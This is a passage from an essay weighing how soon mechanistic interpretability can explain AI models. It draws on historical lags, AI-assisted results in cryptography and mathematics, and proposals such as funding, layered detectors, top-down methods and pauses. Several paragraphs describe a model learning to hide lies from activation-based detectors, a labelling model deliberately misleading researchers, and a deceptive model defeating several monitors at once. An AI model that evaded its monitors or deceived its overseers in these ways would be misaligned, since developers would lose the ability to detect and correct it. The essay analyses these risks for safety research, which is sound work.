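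But doctors knew what a damaged limb looked like. Researchers who want to detect deception inside a model must first establish which internal activity counts as deception, and that may require some of the explanation they hoped to do without. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey of the field, concluded that researchers would have to improve their methods and work out how to apply them to particular goals before they could achieve many of the scientific and practical benefits.

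At the strict end, traders on the forecasting site Manifold use play money to predict how much of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, researchers will be able to explain in terms of its individual parts. The question, *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, closes in 2055 and has stood at 33%. It has too few traders for that number to mean much, but someone could be hopeful about Amodei's scanner and still doubt that anyone will fully explain even an old, small model. In his interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda described interpretability as an attempt at a biology of AI, which could be very useful even if models are too complex for people ever to understand completely.

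### Are AI models easier to study than drugs?

A reader might reasonably set aside the drug lags altogether. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that biologists have made great progress with imperfect measurements and indirect observations, while interpretability researchers have complete access to a model and can repeat any experiment. Goodfire also guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time in 2025, so many obvious ideas may still be untried. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial reason for optimism, but the point about access is right. It also fits the earlier pattern in which people quickly explained faults in things they could take apart and run again.

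Software is the most encouraging comparison, because programmers explained the Log4j flaw within days. But people wrote Log4j in a language designed for people to read, whereas nobody wrote the weights of a language model. Researchers have had complete access to those weights for years, yet can't explain most of what the models do. They don't need new instruments to collect the data, but they still have to work out which quantities matter.

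The main reason to expect a longer wait is that models keep changing. Aspirin stayed the same during the 74 years pharmacologists took to explain it. If researchers need 18 months to explain a model and its developer releases a new one every six months, the newest model they can explain will always be three generations old, even if they never fail. Their methods may carry over to later models, but many of their results won't. For example, a dictionary of 30 million features describes one model, and researchers have to train a new dictionary for the next. If researchers could cut the 18 months to two, they could explain each model while people were still using it.

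A model may also learn to hide what researchers measure. Suppose a developer builds a detector that reads a model's activations for signs of lying, then penalises the model in training whenever the detector flags a lie. Training can stop the flags by making the model honest, or by changing how the model represents a lie so that the detector misses it. Developers can keep their best detectors out of training, but Amodei's cycle of scanning, treating and scanning again still applies some of the same pressure, because developers will keep the versions that pass. This pressure is weaker than in training because they choose among a few versions instead of making millions of small adjustments.

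An AI model might learn to evade the tools used to study it, which drugs and boilers never did. Volkswagen's cars evaded emissions tests, and traders adapt to new rules, but in those cases people did the adapting. The historical lags therefore don't account for a problem that could make an AI model harder to explain than anything in the historical record. How often models learn to evade study will depend partly on whether developers can resist training them against their own detectors.

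### Can AI shorten the lags?

The case for a large speed-up became stronger in October 2026, when AI helped to settle two old questions in mathematics and cryptography.

In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of curves that many computers use for digital signatures. Each came with a seed, a 20-byte number that a standard procedure turns into part of the curve. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected that it had picked them to produce curves it could break. The best explanation available was that an employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joke phrase about deserving a raise and later forgot the wording. Amateur investigators tried to guess the phrase, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for finding it.

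Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator started with a timestamp from the computer's clock. Someone had taken its output 20 bytes at a time and discarded any that did not give a valid curve. An internal version of Claude worked this out in under half an hour. Faridi reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) that the employee who posed the problem did not mention the passphrase theory. That may have helped, though Claude may have known the theory anyway, since it was on the public web.

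One session ended the search for the origin of NIST's elliptic curve seeds, 26 years after the standard came out. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own version of the program and getting the same seeds. He also found that the method gives about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why NIST passed over the other half.

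The other question was whether the proof of the classification of finite simple groups is correct. The classification lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles covering roughly 15,000 pages, so no one person could easily check it all. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

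Earlier attempts give some idea of the speed-up. Han (2026), in *AI writes nearly a million lines of code*, a Chinese newspaper report, says that 15 people spent six years on a computer-checked proof of the odd-order theorem, an important part of the classification. A team based mainly at Tsinghua University used AI to prove that theorem and three others in about seven months. In early September 2026 one of its members still thought a check of the whole classification was a very long way off, but Axiom announced such a check less than eight weeks later.

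The check found a problem in a published argument, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes another route around it. So AI did more than copy mathematicians' work, but it was checking an explanation that people already had. The result is 43.1 million lines long. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 1,500 days to finish it, though nobody has to because Lean checks the steps.

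Both problems were unusually well suited to AI because a computer could check the answers. A wrong guess about the seeds would not have reproduced the published numbers, and Lean rejects faulty proofs. Interpretability has no check as decisive, because several incompatible explanations may pass the same test. AI should help interpretability researchers more if they can turn more of their claims into tests a computer can score.

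Researchers already use AI to label features, a practice called automated interpretability. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet would need about 1,250 working years, and a billion features would take around 42,000. Goodfire also has AI agents run experiments on single neurons. Automation makes it practical to cover a large model, but a list of labels does not explain how the features combine. Researchers also need a way to detect when a labelling model makes mistakes or, in the worst case, deliberately misleads them.

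AI can also find approaches that people have missed. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, describes how an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry in May 2026, using tools from another branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. But he considers it unproven that AI can change how a whole field thinks, and interpretability may need such a change if its present concepts are the wrong ones. He also warns that systematic errors can compound when AI agents propose ideas, test them and build on the results, which is a particular danger in interpretability because wrong explanations are hard to catch.

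If AI speeds up one stage of research, scientists may spend more time waiting for the next, such as having their results checked. Jeannot fears that the volume of machine-generated research could overwhelm peer review. Similarly, curl's maintainers now receive reports of flaws faster than they can deal with them.

Suppose AI does 80% of interpretability work ten times faster, but people do the remaining 20%, such as judging whether an explanation is right, at their old speed. Work that took 100 days would then take 28, so research would run about 3.6 times faster overall. With a 40-year median lag, the chance of success within five years would be 27%, down from the 58% calculated earlier for a tenfold speedup of all the work. Slow experiments should delay interpretability less than biology, because interpretability experiments run on computers, but slow judgement may delay it more, because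 researchers have no agreed standard for a good explanation.

Jeannot also worries that AI may give scientists theories that predict well but that no person can follow. He compares this to chess, where grandmasters trust an engine's move because the engine wins, though they can't always say why the move is good. An AI-written account of a model might likewise predict the model's behaviour in new conditions but be too long or strange for people to understand. Nobody would then know the mechanism, on a strict reading of explanatory understanding, but the account could still be valuable for safety if people could test its predictions themselves. He warns, too, that universities may train fewer scientists if AI can do a doctoral student's work in hours, which would leave fewer people able to check the AI.

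### Four responses

People who agree that interpretability may not be ready in time still disagree about what to do.

Amodei and Goodfire want to speed up interpretability research, and the strongest argument for this is that the field is tiny. Another 150 researchers at a million dollars each would cost $150 million a year. If that doubled the pace of research, then assuming a 40-year median lag, the chance of success within five years would rise from 8% to 16%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that the US government make interpretability a research priority, sign agreements with companies and laboratories to look for security weaknesses in AI, and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI for high-stakes work.

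The funding proposal is easy to support, because the benefit could be large and the cost is small compared with what companies spend on building models. Doubling the number of researchers wouldn't necessarily double the pace of research, especially if progress depends on a new idea, but the funding looks worthwhile even to someone who expects it to fail. The buying preference is harder to put into practice, because agencies would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, and according to the memo, such a ranking is currently difficult to define.

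Nanda would treat interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. He once thought it could realistically lead to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but faking its internal activity should be harder. He now thinks this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than other methods. Behavioural tests have serious flaws, but so do the tools for reading a model's internals, and he sees no sign that the tools' flaws are easier to fix.

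Imperfect methods can still work well together. If two detectors each catch 80% of problems and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. Five such detectors would miss about one problem in 3,000, but if they all miss the same problems, five are no better than one. Interpretability is useful alongside behavioural tests because it is likely to fail in different ways, though a capable model trying to deceive its developers might defeat several methods at once. Nanda doubts that any mix of current methods would be reliable against an AI much smarter than people. His case for combining methods is strongest for earlier systems, which should be easier to monitor and may be able to help with the research.

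Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that researchers should give up the mechanistic aim. They thought years of effort had produced few useful results, and that this was to be expected because a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain. People probably can't reduce its behaviour to simple mechanisms that they can hold in their heads. They prefer to work from the top down, finding broad patterns of activity that correspond to something like honesty and learning to measure and adjust them.

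The steam engine supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument for top-down work better than they might expect. Carnot found the limit on an engine's efficiency by ignoring its valves and pistons and considering only heat and temperature. In a modern example, Anthropic researchers used a single pattern of activity to suppress a model's suspicion that it was being tested, without needing to trace the circuits behind it. But a broad pattern can mislead people who don't know what produces it, as in the heart trial, where drugs suppressed the extra beats and more patients died. Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote before the 2026 results on single neurons, which make the mechanistic aim look less hopeless. Their argument is a good reason to move some researchers to top-down work, but a weaker reason to end mechanistic work.

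The remaining option is to slow AI down until understanding improves. Amodei proposed a limited version in 2025. If export controls on chips gave the United States a lead of one or two years over China, he wrote, American companies could use part of it to make interpretability more reliable. Without a lead, he thought, competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible. Lifland and colleagues go further and call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to ensure the safety of an AI that surpasses human researchers. The AI Futures Project had already published tentative proposals for American regulation in August 2026.

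The earlier calculation suggests that the timing of a pause matters a great deal. With a median lag of 40 years, two extra years of research at the historical pace add only about a 3% chance of success, while two years at ten times that pace add 29%. A pause would therefore produce much more understanding if it began once AI could do most of the research, but relying on the AI would also be most dangerous then, and competitors would be most tempted to continue. Pausing too early could delay the tools that make research faster, while waiting too long might make a pause impossible.

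Developers would also have to decide when a pause should end. Waiting for an accepted account of how models work could take decades, judging by the historical lags, and few governments or companies would wait that long. Developers could instead end the pause once outside teams can reliably find flaws that others have hidden in a model, including kinds the teams have not practised on. Interpretability could pass that test much sooner, though planted flaws are an imperfect stand-in for real ones.
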